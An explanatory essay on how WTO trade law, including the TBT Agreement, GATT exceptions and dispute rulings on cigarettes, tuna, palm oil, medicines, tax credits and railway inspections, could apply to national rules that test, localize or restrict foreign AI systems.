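### Should foreign AI be "locally responsible"?

The legal scholar Anupam Chander argues that governments should insist on "locally responsible" AI, but that trade law should still protect foreign suppliers from unjustified demands. He gives the example of Volvo's system for detecting large animals, which at first failed to recognize kangaroos because of the way they jump. Volvo then trained it on film of kangaroos by the roadside. Chander thinks such problems can justify special scrutiny of foreign AI, but warns that governments need a good reason for any extra burden. He is also wary of rules that apply only to companies above a certain size, since a government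 could set the threshold just above the size of its domestic firms to exempt them.

Chander tests the argument on two imaginary cases. In the first, a country forbids unlicensed medical diagnosis and has no way to license an AI, so a foreign app that checks skin for cancer cannot enter. The developer argues that the country promised to open its market for data processing. Chander expects this argument to fail because the app's service is medical diagnosis, and data processing is only an input. A country that has made no commitment on health services can keep the app out.

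By the same reasoning, Chander argues that a country that has opened its market for diagnosis could not require a foreign provider to use domestic AI, because the commitment also covers the inputs to diagnosis. If panels agreed, governments could not impose this common kind of localization requirement in any sector they had fully opened, unless an exception applied.

In the second case, a country bans automated decisions on insurance claims. Its own insurers use human staff, while foreign insurers with local offices rely on AI. The foreign insurers' home government could argue that the ban is a quota of zero, as in *US – Gambling*. That argument looks weaker here, because the insurers could still sell policies if they hired people to decide claims. The home government could also argue that the ban favours domestic insurers, but it would have to show that the automated and human services compete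 with each other. The importing country might reply that the ban protects human dignity, and therefore public morals. The home government would then point to Germany, which allows automated insurance decisions but requires insurers to offer a human review of refusals. Chander concedes that the existing rules give no clear answer to such disputes, and he hopes internationally agreed frameworks for responsible AI will help.

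Liu and Lin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Trade Governance*, are more cautious about international standards. They want the WTO to defer more to local values, and they point out that the TBT Agreement can turn voluntary standards, often written by private bodies, into legal obligations. Their argument is strongest where countries disagree about values, such as whether a machine should decide an insurance claim, and weaker where a test can settle the question, such as whether a car detects kangaroos.

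### How governments complain

A company can't sue at the WTO, so it has to persuade a government to act. Under the TBT Agreement, the process often starts before a rule takes effect. A government must notify other WTO members of a draft technical regulation or testing procedure that may significantly affect trade if the draft departs from international standards or no such standards exist. Other governments can comment on the draft. If their comments don't resolve the problem, they can raise a specific trade concern in the TBT Committee, where others may support them. The last step is a formal dispute, in which a panel rules on whether the measure breaks the treaties.

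Few complaints lead to a formal ruling. By late 2025 governments had sent the committee more than 61,000 notifications and raised 886 concerns, but only 11 disputes had led to findings under the agreement. The WTO treats this as evidence that discussion works, though governments had officially reported only 12 concerns as resolved and 13 as partly resolved. The true numbers are probably higher, because governments don't have to report when a concern is resolved. When the WTO's goods council asked its members about old concerns in 2025, they described close to half as at least partly resolved.

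Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, examined the concerns that governments had raised in the TBT Committee about digital products, such as those over cybersecurity rules or AI. There were 47 by mid-2025, 25 of them raised since 2020. The United States raised 25 of the 47, China 21, the European Union 18 and Japan 17, often jointly. Nineteen were against China and 16 against the European Union. Smaller developing countries hardly took part. Lachmann left out complaints only about testing procedures, such as the location of laboratories, so the count misses some of the disputes that matter most for local testing.

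Some governments replied that the committee had no business discussing their measures:

- Russia denied that its rule on pre-installing Russian software was a technical regulation. The United States answered that mandatory pre-installation is a product characteristic.
- India argued that its telecoms rules served national security and so fell outside the agreement. The United States pointed out that the agreement itself lists national security among the legitimate aims of regulation.
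- China argued that data residency and transfers of data abroad went beyond the agreement.

Lachmann found few such objections, and no recent ones. For example, the European Union answered China's concern about the AI Act without disputing that it belonged there.

Agreeing to discuss a measure did not always lead to a real discussion. By November 2025, governments had raised concerns about China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times and its encryption law 27 times. They had raised concerns about another Chinese measure 37 times before they stopped in 2023. At one meeting in 2018, both sides mostly referred back to their statements at the previous meeting. Lachmann describes this as increasingly common but does not calculate how often it happens. But China did abandon one of its cybersecurity measures, and complainants acknowledged constructive replies from Viet Nam.

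Service suppliers get even less help. By 2025 governments had raised only six digital trade concerns in the WTO's services council, but more than 71 elsewhere about AI-related goods such as chips and the metals used to make them.

### Rulings without a final court

The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members and too few remained. Panels still hear cases, including China's challenge to tax credits under the US Inflation Reduction Act, but a panel's ruling does not become binding while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can therefore appeal "into the void" and leave the case unfinished, which prevents the winner from obtaining the WTO's permission to retaliate.

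Some members have instead agreed to send appeals in disputes between them to a small panel of arbitrators, whose decision is final. This Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement began in 2020 and includes China, the European Union and Japan, but not the United States or India. It matters for AI because China raised 14 of the 16 digital concerns about European measures, and the European Union has raised many about Chinese ones. A dispute between those two could still end in a binding ruling, whereas the losing side in an American complaint against China could block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot currently hear cases.

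Even a working court could not guarantee compliance. After *US – Gambling*, the United States did not open its market to Antigua's betting sites, and the WTO allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. Governments can also act outside the WTO. Since a 2021 change in its law, the European Union can impose countermeasures on a country that blocks a ruling by appealing to a WTO appeals body that cannot hear the case.

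Lachmann suggests another reason no digital concern has yet become a dispute: the complaining governments may want to remain free to adopt similar policies. Repeating a complaint still presses the other government to justify its measure and shows companies at home that their government is defending them. A foreign AI developer's objection is usually most useful while a rule is still a draft, because officials can then change it without admitting that it broke a treaty.

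## How do trade panels find discrimination in a rule that looks neutral?

If a government requires safety tests only for AI models above a certain size, and only foreign models are that large, domestic developers have no testing costs. Such a rule may amount to de facto discrimination. Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement, which applies national treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment to technical regulations, forbids both de facto and explicit discrimination.

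Trade panels worked out how to tell hidden discrimination from sound regulation mainly in disputes over cigarettes, tuna and biofuel. If a government challenged a rule on driving systems or medical software, a panel would probably start from those cases.

### The test under Article 2.1

A panel takes three steps:

1. **It decides whether the products are alike.** Products are "like" if they compete with each other, which panels judge from their physical properties, their uses, consumers' views and their customs classification. As Tobacco Control Laws' *Indonesia v. United States* explains, health risks matter here only if they affect competition, for example because buyers avoid the riskier product.
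2. **It looks for harm to the imports' competitive position.** *Questions on Impact of Cloves on GATT National Treatment* (2012) stresses that a panel compares all the like imports from the complaining country with all the like domestic products, so the misfortune of one importer is not enough. The panel doesn't need trade statistics, because it can infer the harm from how the rule works.
3. **It asks whether the harm "stems exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction".** The distinction must serve a proper aim, and the government must apply it even-handedly.

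The Appellate Body added the last step because the TBT Agreement has no list of general exceptions like the one in Article XX of the GATT. Without that step, almost any safety rule that kept a popular foreign product off the market would break Article 2.1.

### Clove cigarettes and menthol

In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with any distinctive flavour except tobacco or menthol, to discourage young people from smoking. Most of the clove cigarettes sold in the country came from Indonesia, while American factories made nearly all the menthol ones. Indonesia complained, and in *US – Clove Cigarettes* (2012) the Appellate Body ruled in its favour.

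The United States argued on appeal that clove and menthol cigarettes were not alike. According to ASIL's *The WTO Appellate Body Outlaws Discrimination in U.S. Flavored Cigarette Ban*, the Appellate Body relied on the panel's finding that young people saw the two as similar "for purposes of starting to smoke". The law clearly harmed sales of clove cigarettes, since it banned them and left competing menthol cigarettes in the shops.

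The case therefore depended on whether the United States had a good reason to spare menthol. Flavoured cigarettes appeal to young people partly because the flavour masks the harshness of the smoke. Menthol also masks it, according to a passage quoted in *The Cloves AB Report* (2012), so the reason for banning cloves applied equally to menthol. The United States replied that a menthol ban might strain the health system and create a black market, according to *The U.S. – Clove Cigarettes Panel Report* (2011). The Appellate Body doubted this, because menthol smokers are addicted to nicotine and could still have bought ordinary cigarettes.

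The ruling allowed the United States to ban clove cigarettes, as long as it did not exempt a domestic product that posed the same problem. According to the WTO's appeal report, the panel had rejected Indonesia's claim that the ban restricted trade more than necessary. A rule can therefore pass the necessity test and still discriminate because of one exemption. The two governments settled the dispute in 2014, and menthol cigarettes stayed on sale.

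### Tuna and the risk to dolphins

In the eastern tropical Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins. Some crews catch the tuna by chasing the dolphins and encircling them with nets, a method known as setting on dolphins. The United States barred tuna caught this way from carrying a "dolphin-safe" label. Mexico's fleet relied on the method, so its tuna lost the advantage of the label, while American and other foreign tuna kept it. Shops could legally sell unlabelled tuna, but the Appellate Body treated the scheme as mandatory because sellers could not make any other dolphin-safe claim.

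Boats that used other methods in the eastern tropical Pacific also needed a certificate that they had not killed or seriously injured any dolphins. Boats in most other waters needed no such certificate, although other fishing methods kill dolphins too. In 2012 the Appellate Body accepted that setting nets on dolphins deserved strict treatment, but found that the United States had done too little about the dangers to dolphins elsewhere.

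The idea that a rule must be "calibrated" to risk comes from the dispute over the dolphin-safe tuna label. A panel estimates the risk to dolphins from each fishing method in each area, then checks whether the differences in the label's requirements match the differences in risk. Suppose one fishery kills 100 dolphins in every 1,000 hauls and another kills five. A government could then demand an independent observer in the first and only a captain's statement in the second. If the second fishery killed 90, the same difference would be hard to justify.

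The United States needed two attempts to satisfy this test. In 2013 it required captains in other waters to certify that no dolphins had been killed or seriously injured. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2015 that the scheme was still not calibrated to the risks. *Risk and Regulatory Calibration*, by Coglianese and Sapir, examines that decision. The United States revised the scheme again in 2016, and panels found that all its main parts, including the rules on certification and on tracking the tuna, matched the risks. The Appellate Body agreed in December 2018, ten years after Mexico first complained.

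The parties even disagreed about what counts as risk. Mexico challenged the panels' decision to count only dolphin deaths and injuries, which the American trade office (USTR) defends in its *Executive Summary of the U.S. Appellee Submission* (2017). *The Tuna-Dolphin Appellate Body 21.5 Ruling* (2015) objects to the length of the case and accuses Mexico of using the compliance stage to reopen questions that the Appellate Body had already decided. Calibration makes such challenges easier, because a complainant can usually find some risk that a rule treats slightly too lightly.

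### Palm oil and uncertain science

European Union rules require transport to get a rising share of its energy from renewable sources, and biofuel made from crops can count towards the target. But when farmers sell their crops for fuel, someone else may clear a forest to grow the missing food, perhaps on another continent. This is called indirect land-use change. Emissions from the clearing can cancel the benefit of replacing fossil fuel, so the European Union decided to phase out crops with a high risk of causing it.

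A crop counts as high-risk if it exceeds all three of these thresholds:

| Measure of the crop's worldwide expansion | Threshold | Palm oil | Soybean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly growth in area since 2008 | 1% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| The same growth in hectares | 100,000 | 702,500 | 3,183,500 |
| Adjusted share of expansion onto carbon-rich land | 10% | 41.92% | 8% |

The adjusted share combines expansion into forest (F) with expansion into wetland (W), mainly peat, which stores more carbon. It also takes account of how much energy a hectare of the crop yields:

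Adjusted share = (F + 2.6 × W) ÷ productivity factor

For palm oil, this gives (45% + 2.6 × 23%) ÷ 2.5 = 41.92%. The European Union estimated that at about 14%, emissions from cleared land would cancel the savings from the fuel. It reduced that figure by 30% as a precaution, which put the threshold at roughly 10%. Oil palm was the only crop above it, and palm oil biofuel was due to stop counting towards the targets by 2030.

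Malaysia and Indonesia brought separate complaints. In Malaysia's, *European Union and Certain Member States* (2024), the WTO panel found that fuels made from palm, rapeseed and soybean oil were alike. They are nearly perfect substitutes in warm climates, although palm-based fuel works less well in the cold. The European Union said drivers would avoid palm oil if they knew it was in their fuel, but the panel found too little evidence of this.

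The European Union had not banned palm-based fuel. But biofuel costs more than fossil fuel, so suppliers buy it almost entirely to meet the targets, and a fuel that no longer counts toward them has hardly any buyers. European companies that made fuel from palm oil also stood to lose. But palm-based fuel was the only biofuel Malaysia sold to the European Union, while European producers of rapeseed fuel could gain customers. The panel concluded that the rule harmed Malaysia's exports.

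Both sides agreed that nobody could directly observe indirect land-use change or measure it precisely. Malaysia argued that such change therefore could not justify treating crops differently. The panel declined to settle the scientific debate and asked whether the evidence as a whole provided "a reasonable basis" for the distinction and for the way the European Union applied it. The evidence had to come from respected sources and meet scientific standards, but it could represent a minority view. The panel reasoned that a stricter standard would prevent governments from regulating real risks that scientists could not quantify. It found the choice of crops, the formula and the 10% threshold acceptable under this standard.

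Malaysia also wanted the European Union to judge each country by its own record on deforestation. The panel disagreed, because demand for a crop in one country can lead to forest clearance in another. It added that Malaysia's efforts to protect its forests would show up in the worldwide figures only if those figures were updated.

A government that restricts a product on the basis of past trends must check regularly that they continue, and the European Union had not done so. Its figures covered 2008 to 2016, and it had missed its own deadline of 30 June 2021 for reviewing them. It blamed the pandemic but did not explain how the pandemic had prevented the review. The panel did not find that the figures were wrong, and said palm oil would still have been the only high-risk crop under many of the alternative values Malaysia proposed. It still found that the failure to review the figures breached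 Article 2.1.

The panel also criticized an exemption for batches of palm-based fuel that producers could certify as low-risk, for example because they had grown the crop on abandoned land. The criteria were so vague that producers could not use the exemption until more detailed rules appeared. Producers could also claim it only within ten years of improving their farming, which put oil palms at a disadvantage because a new tree takes about four years to bear fruit, while the other seven crops on the European Union's list grow and ripen within a year. Malaysia also won some of its claims about the certification procedure and the lack of notification.

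Indonesia's case ended with much the same findings in January 2025. According to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2025), the European Union took the report to confirm that the EU framework was compatible with WTO law, provided the EU made certain changes.

### The dissent on palm oil

One panellist thought that singling out palm oil was arbitrary and partly protectionist. In 2017 the European Parliament had called for an end to palm-based biofuel and recommended oils from "domestically cultivated rape and sunflower seeds". In the same resolution, Parliament acknowledged that soybean and rapeseed could have a larger environmental footprint than palm oil. Soybean and rapeseed also had higher estimated emissions from indirect land-use change in seven of nine studies that compared the crops. A European Commission legal opinion on an earlier proposal to exclude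 only palm oil had found "a lack of sound scientific evidence" for treating it differently.

The panellist also questioned whether the formula measured the right thing, arguing that the total amount of cleared land matters more for the climate than a crop's adjusted share. Palm oil has a much higher adjusted share than soybean, but soybean is expanding over a much larger area. Multiplying each crop's yearly growth in hectares by its adjusted share gives about 295,000 for palm oil and about 255,000 for soybean.

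The majority replied that the European Union wanted to know what would happen if demand for a crop increased. For that purpose, the share is more useful than the total, because it shows how much of each additional hectare is likely to replace forest or peat. This is a good reason to use the formula, but it does not explain why the studies gave soybean higher emissions. The majority did not have to explain this, because it required only a reasonable basis for restricting palm oil. A panel that required calibration would have had to compare the two crops much more closely.

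### How strict should the test be?

The word "exclusively" is the most disputed part of the test. Critics argue that the standard is too strict, because even a well-meant rule usually includes compromises that slightly disadvantage some imports. If the government has to show that none of the harm comes from those compromises, a panel can almost always find a flaw.

Howse (2012), in *More from Rob Howse on the Clove Cigarettes Case*, defends the Appellate Body's approach. A panel examines the government's reasons only after finding that a rule hurts imports significantly more than domestic products. Howse thinks it should then ask whether a legitimate distinction accounts for the harm. The clove case supports this view because the American law named no country and had a serious health aim, so only a close look at the menthol exemption could reveal the discrimination.

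The United States wants a narrower test. It told the palm oil panel that the treaty's text doesn't support the "exclusively" requirement, and that a rule is lawful if factors unrelated to a product's foreign origin explain the harm to imports. Under that test, the United States could have defended its clove ban by pointing to the number of Americans who smoked menthol. The narrower test would give regulators more freedom, but a government could usually find some neutral characteristic that separates foreign products from domestic ones.

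The trade-law scholar Petros Mavroidis would change the first step instead. Governments write safety rules because people would otherwise buy the dangerous product, so dangerous and safe products will usually compete and count as "like". Mavroidis would compare them by how they affect the rule's aim. The original panel in the clove case took a similar approach, but the Appellate Body rejected it.

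The palm oil panel said it was applying the Appellate Body's test, which neither side had challenged. In practice it was more lenient, because it never asked whether the treatment of each crop was calibrated to that crop's risk. A future panel could cite the tuna rulings for the strict version or the palm oil reports for the lenient one. The Appellate Body cannot settle which is right as long as it is unable to hear appeals.

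### One AI rule under each version

Suppose a law bars developers from selling any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations until the national laboratory finds that the model gives no serious help with cyberattacks. Four foreign models exceed the threshold. The largest domestic model used half the threshold amount, so it is exempt. The tests delay each foreign model by four months.

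Assume the panel treats the models as goods and the law as a technical regulation. Article 5.1.1 of the TBT Agreement similarly bans discrimination in testing procedures. The panel would decide mainly under the necessity test whether the national laboratory has to run the tests itself or could accept results from abroad.

If businesses regard the domestic model as an alternative to the foreign ones, they are "like" products. A four-month delay is clearly a disadvantage in a fast-moving market. The government's best reply at this stage would be that most models from the complaining country are small and also exempt, so the law does little harm to that country's products as a group. If that argument fails, the outcome depends on the third step.

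Under the strict version, the panel would ask whether the threshold separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. The most useful evidence would be the results of all five models on the same set of hacking tasks. If the foreign models complete about 60% of the tasks and the domestic model completes 10%, the exemption makes sense. But if the domestic model completes 55%, the threshold exempts a domestic product with nearly the same risk, much as the American law exempted menthol cigarettes.

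Under the American version, the law would probably survive either result. It applies based on a model's size, so a domestic developer that trained a larger model would also have to submit it. The complaining government would need evidence that officials had chosen size as the criterion because of who would benefit. For example, officials might have raised the threshold from 10²⁵ operations in an earlier draft after a domestic company objected.

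A panel that followed the palm oil reports would ask the government for respectable evidence that larger models generally pose greater risks, but not for proof that the threshold was set at the best possible level. The government would have to keep its evidence up to date, which is especially important for AI because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with less computing power. It would also need clear criteria for any exemption, such as one for large models with strong safeguards.

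| What the evidence shows | Strict version | American version | Reasonable basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The domestic model completes 10% of the tasks, and officials review the threshold every year | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| The domestic model completes 55%, but recent research still links size to risk in general | Probably unlawful | Lawful | Probably lawful |
| Nobody has tested the domestic model, the threshold relies on data from 2023, and a promised review is overdue | Probably unlawful | Lawful | Unlawful |
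| Officials raised the threshold to spare a domestic company | Probably unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful if the panel finds the evidence of motive convincing |

The versions differ most clearly in the second case, and choosing between them is hard. Any numerical threshold will treat some similar models differently, so a panel that required size to match risk perfectly would reject nearly all thresholds. But if it accepted a general link between size and risk, it could miss a threshold that officials had set to favor their own industry.

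The choice also affects who must produce evidence. In the tuna case, the Appellate Body asked whether the United States had shown that its distinction was legitimate. By that standard, the government in this example would have to test the domestic model or explain why it hadn't. The palm oil panel said a complainant had to do more than offer a different scientific opinion or point out imperfections. Under that approach, a foreign government would need strong evidence about the domestic model, which could be hard to get if its developer did not allow outside testing.

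The government could avoid most of this uncertainty by giving every model a short screening test and requiring the full tests only for those that do well on the hacking tasks. Large foreign models might still face most of the delays, but the reason would be their measured abilities, and a domestic model with the same abilities would be delayed too.

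## When is a local requirement necessary for safety?

Screening every model would remove most of the discrimination in that example. A foreign developer could still object that its model had already passed the same tests abroad, and that repeating them caused a four-month delay without improving safety. In trade law, this is an argument about necessity. A requirement is necessary if the government has no other realistic measure that would protect people equally well and restrict trade less.

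The main tests are in two provisions. Under Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement, a technical regulation must not be "more trade-restrictive than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective". Its open-ended list of legitimate objectives includes health, safety, the environment, national security and the prevention of deception. Article XX(b) of the GATT provides an exception for measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health.

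### How a panel weighs a requirement

A panel first identifies the aim of the measure. It then considers how much the measure contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and how serious the consequences would be if the aim were not met. After that, it usually compares the measure with alternatives that the complaining government proposes. An alternative shows that the measure is unnecessary only if the alternative restricts trade less, contributes as much to the aim, and is reasonably available.

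Suppose a government requires its own laboratory to test whether imported driving systems detect pedestrians at night, and that ten of every 100 systems suppliers submit have a dangerous fault.

| Measure | Delay for the supplier | Dangerous systems caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full test in the national laboratory | 6 months | 9 |
| Foreign test results, with no local check | None | 6 |
| Foreign test results and a short trial on local roads | 2 weeks | 9 |

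The government can refuse to rely on foreign results alone, because doing so would let four dangerous systems onto the roads instead of one. It would have trouble refusing foreign results combined with a short trial. If the country has the staff and roads for such a trial, the full test is more restrictive than necessary.

Evidence is rarely this clear, so a panel has to decide how much uncertainty about an alternative to accept, given how serious the harm could be. A regulator has a better reason to insist on a proven test when a fault could kill someone than when it would produce a clumsy translation.

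Governments may choose their own level of protection, even a very high one. In *EC – Asbestos* (2001), Canada argued that France could have allowed asbestos under controlled conditions instead of banning it. The Appellate Body rejected this alternative because France had decided to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease, and controlled use would have left some workers at risk. But a panel compares the alternative with what the rule achieves rather than what the government says it wants. The government in the example can't reject the short trial for missing one dangerous system in ten, because its own test also misses one in ten.

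### Who has to prove what

Under Article XX, a government defending a measure must show that the measure was necessary. If the complaining government names a plausible alternative, the defending government must show that it could not reasonably use that alternative or that the alternative would not work as well.

Under Article 2.2, the complaining government must make its case first, including some evidence that its alternative is reasonably available. In the WTO's *Russia* (2020), the Appellate Body explained that Article XX provides exceptions for measures that break the rules, whereas Article 2.2 is itself one of the rules, so whoever alleges a breach must support the allegation. The complainant has to show that the alternative's cost would not obviously be prohibitive and that its technical difficulties would not be overwhelming. It doesn't need a detailed plan or a precise budget, because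 the alternative is hypothetical. The defending government must then answer with specific evidence.

This difference makes some localization requirements much easier to defend than others. If a government tests how every driving system behaves, a foreign government that considers the test excessive must first present evidence that it is. A government that admits only systems built in its own country almost certainly breaks the GATT's national treatment rule, and must itself prove that local production is necessary for safety.

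### Turkey's medicines

Turkey's public health insurer pays for listed medicines that patients collect from pharmacies. The government required foreign producers of certain medicines to commit to making them in Turkey. If a producer refused or broke its commitment, the insurer stopped paying for the product. The European Union complained, and a panel ruled against Turkey in 2021. The Appellate Body could not hear an appeal, so the two sides agreed to send it to three arbitrators, who upheld the result in the WTO's *Turkey* (2022).

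Turkey first relied on the exemption for government purchases. The arbitrators accepted that a government might buy through an intermediary, but found that the insurer did not obtain the medicines in any sense. Pharmacies bought and owned the stock, and doctors, pharmacists and patients decided who received it. The insurer only chose what to cover, set the price and paid the bill. By the same reasoning, a public insurer that reimburses hospitals for using diagnostic devices with built-in AI could not use the exemption to require domestic devices.

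Turkey's second defence was public health. It argued that heavy reliance on imported medicines could lead to a long-term shortage. Prices in Turkey were low, so foreign producers might sell elsewhere, and a fall in the lira might make imports unaffordable. The panel agreed that access to medicines was a vital aim and that a government may act before a shortage occurs. But it concluded that Turkey had not designed the rule to prevent one.

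The panel had asked for evidence of the risk, and Turkey could not name a medicine that had run short for either of the reasons it gave. The argument was also too general, because any country that imports an essential product could make it, and trade itself would then become a health risk. Most of the legal documents behind the rule did not mention public health, and the rest mentioned it only in general terms. Together they pointed to an industrial policy whose target was to raise domestic factories' share of demand, by value, from 40% to 60%. The panel saw no rational connection between that target and a steady supply of safe, affordable medicines.

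Because the rule failed at this stage, the panel never asked whether it was necessary. Turkey complained that the panel had demanded "a substantial degree of probability" that the shortage would happen. The arbitrators instead read the panel's report to mean that evidence of such a probability makes a government's case easier to prove, but that the government can succeed without it if the risk is more than hypothetical.

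In *Turkey* (2023), Weihuan Zhou argues that the panel went too far and that the arbitrators should have corrected it. No earlier ruling had rejected a health defence under Article XX(b) at the design stage alone. At that stage, panels had usually asked only whether a measure was "not incapable" of serving its aim, and had left the harder questions to the necessity stage. Turkey had submitted evidence of some shortages and of COVID-19's disruption of medicine supplies. Zhou accepts that the rule was mainly meant to develop Turkish industry, but points out that governments often have mixed aims. In Zhou's view, a better ruling would have accepted the health aim and asked whether the European Union's proposed alternatives would have served it equally well.

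That approach might have led to the same result and would have been more useful to other governments. A country worried about shortages needs to know whether to build a stockpile, sign contracts with several suppliers or do something else. The ruling gives it little guidance beyond the need for better evidence. Still, the panel reasonably asked for a specific risk. A government that says dependence on foreign AI endangers patients should be able to say which service might fail, why, and how its rule would keep that service running.

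### Tax credits and public morals

The United States gave a different reason for favouring domestic products. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, a wind or solar project can receive a base tax credit wherever its materials come from. It receives a bonus if all its structural steel and iron, and a set share of its manufactured components, come from the United States. For most projects, that share rises from 40% before 2025 to 55% from 2027. China complained about these rules in 2024.

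The United States did not deny that the bonus broke the rules on national treatment and subsidies. It argued that the measures were "necessary to protect public morals" (USTR, 2025), an aim that Article XX(a) of the GATT allows. It accused China of immoral conduct in the renewable energy industry, including forced labour, theft, coercion and unfair competition, and said the bonus would reduce American reliance on the results.

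In January 2026 the panel accepted that Americans have moral objections to forced labour and theft. It was not persuaded that the same was true of unfair competition, partly because the United States also intervenes in markets to gain dominance in energy, AI and semiconductors. In *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*, Jingyuan Zhou concludes from this that a government can't condemn a practice as immoral while engaging in something similar.

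The panel then asked whether the bonus was designed to protect those morals. *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* (Galbraith and Wu, 2026) describes how the panel looked at the law's text and history, officials' statements, and the way the credits worked. The law did not mention morals. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and senators had defended it in economic terms.

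The structure of the credits was at least as damaging to the US government's moral argument. A project built entirely with Chinese steel could still claim the base credit, so the government was subsidizing a product it called morally objectionable. Steel from Japan or Canada disqualified a project from the bonus just as Chinese steel did, although the United States had not accused those countries of the same conduct. Even under the strictest threshold, 45% of the components could come from China. The panel concluded that the steel rule "does not, and cannot, express any kind of moral disapprobation".

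As in the Turkish case, the panel stopped there without considering necessity. It recommended that the United States withdraw the bonus by 1 October 2026. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) reports that the United States appealed to the idle Appellate Body on 23 February. The ruling is therefore not binding, although later panels may find its reasoning persuasive.

Naidu also quotes Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, who thinks that a defence based on conserving natural resources or protecting life would have been more plausible, and that the Trump administration did not want to defend President Biden's climate policy. That defence would have faced a similar difficulty, because the United States would have had to explain how using American steel in a wind farm does more to protect the climate.

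Both rulings make it harder to invent a safety reason after a complaint has begun. They may also lead governments to state one from the start, since an official who wants to protect a domestic chatbot can easily add a paragraph on public safety to the draft law. It is harder to disguise how a rule works. Suppose a health ministry pays hospitals 10% more for each scan if they use AI trained in the country, and calls this a patient safety measure. Hospitals could still use any foreign tool, however inaccurate, and would earn the extra money even if the domestic tool they used was poor.

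### Repeating a test that a supplier has passed abroad

Most local AI testing has a more believable aim than these measures did, so disputes over it are more likely to concern how much testing is enough. The TBT Agreement has several rules on this, some much firmer than others.

| Article | What it requires | What it could mean for a driving system |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2 | Testing procedures no stricter than necessary to give adequate confidence that products comply | No six-month test if a two-week trial gives enough confidence |
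| 6.1 | Accepting foreign test results whenever possible, if they give equivalent assurance | Accepting a Japanese laboratory's report that the system meets the importing country's own rule |
| 2.7 | Giving "positive consideration" to accepting foreign regulations as equivalent | Accepting that a system which meets Japan's rule is safe enough |
| 2.4 | Using relevant international standards as a basis for regulations, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate | Starting from an international test for detecting pedestrians |
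| 2.8 | Writing rules about performance instead of design, wherever appropriate | Requiring the car to detect kangaroos, not requiring film of kangaroos in its training data |

Article 6.1 lets the importing government decide whether the foreign procedure is as reliable as its own. The government may first want to discuss the foreign laboratory's competence, and it must take into account any accreditation showing that the laboratory meets international guidelines. This discretion is a safeguard for regulators, but a government can also use it to stall, by never looking into the laboratory's competence and saying for years that it is not yet satisfied.

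The duty in Article 2.7 is weaker still, because a government can meet it by considering a foreign rule and then rejecting it. But accepting a foreign rule is also a bigger step than accepting a foreign test. A laboratory in a country that drives on the right may be able to test whether a car obeys Japanese traffic law, even though its own country's traffic law would not work in Japan, where people drive on the left.

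International standards carry more legal weight. If a regulation pursues one of the aims listed in Article 2.2 and follows a relevant international standard, a panel presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle unless the complaining government proves otherwise. A country can depart from a standard that would not work there, for instance because of its climate or geography. For AI, the available standard often doesn't address the question the regulator has to decide. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organization manages AI, so it would be little help to a regulator deciding how many pedestrians a car may fail to detect.

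Article 2.8 is the most relevant to demands for local training data, since a regulator can usually test how a car drives without prescribing how it was trained. The article applies only "wherever appropriate", so a regulator might have a reason to look at how the system was built if a test can't measure a hazard well. Malaysia's claim under this article failed in the palm oil dispute, as did its claims under Articles 2.2 and 2.4.

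### Russia's railway inspections

The most detailed ruling on testing procedures concerns railway equipment. Russia required certificates for this equipment and periodically sent inspectors to the factories to check that products still complied. After fighting began in eastern Ukraine in 2014, it stopped sending inspectors to Ukrainian factories, suspended 73 certificates and rejected applications for new ones. RFE/RL reports that the affected companies' exports to Russia fell from $1.7 billion in 2013 to $51 million in the first seven months of 2015.

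Ukraine argued that Russia was using the inspections as a pretext to keep Ukrainian products out. The panel disagreed in 2018. According to The Moscow Times (2018), the panel accepted that inspectors would have been risking their lives in Ukraine. The Appellate Body upheld the finding that Ukraine had not proved a systematic policy of blocking imports. The panel had found other possible causes for the fall in trade, and press reports about tension between the two governments were not specific enough to prove a plan against railway products.

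The WTO's Appellate Body did not find that Russia had discriminated against Ukrainian manufacturers, although RFE/RL reported that it had agreed with Ukraine on this point. Article 5.1.1's ban on discrimination in testing protects only suppliers "in a comparable situation". The panel had decided that Ukrainian suppliers were not in a comparable situation to those elsewhere, basing this mainly on security in Ukraine as a whole. The Appellate Body said the panel should have looked more closely at the particular suppliers and where their factories were, and overturned its finding that Ukraine had failed to prove discrimination.

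On necessity, Ukraine proposed four alternatives to suspending the certificates:

- **Talks with the producers about safe visits.** The Appellate Body rejected this because nobody could know how the talks would end, and Ukraine had not described the security arrangements in any detail.
- **Inspections by Belarus or Kazakhstan, Russia's partners in a customs union.** Ukraine had not shown that the Russian agency could hand its task to another country's officials. The power to recognize a foreign certificate does not include the power to order a foreign inspection.
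- **Inspections by non-Russian experts.** Ukraine pointed out that Russian rules did not forbid this, but the absence of a ban did not show that the idea was workable.
- **Inspections away from the factory.** Russian rules already allowed these if the last inspection had found no faults and no customers had complained. The panel wanted Ukraine to prove that each product met those conditions. The Appellate Body ruled that this was asking too much.

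Russian law provided for off-site inspections, which was some evidence that Russia could use them. But the panel had not examined whether they would have given Russia enough confidence in the products, so the Appellate Body could not finish the analysis. It overturned the panel's finding in Russia's favour but did not find against Russia.

The panel did rule against Russia on one important point, finding that it broke WTO rules by refusing to accept certificates issued in Belarus and Kazakhstan for Ukrainian products. On appeal, Russia argued unsuccessfully that no such policy existed and that the panel had no authority to rule on it.

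For AI, off-site inspection will usually be a stronger alternative than it was for trains. A laboratory can test a chatbot over the internet, or run a copy of the model on its own computers if the developer provides one. A government that suspends a foreign chatbot because its inspectors can't visit the developer would have to explain what they could learn only by being there. It might point to the physical security of the servers or the accuracy of the developer's records. The complaining government, in turn, would probably have to do more than say that remote testing is possible in principle. It should be able to describe the access testers would get and the results they could check.

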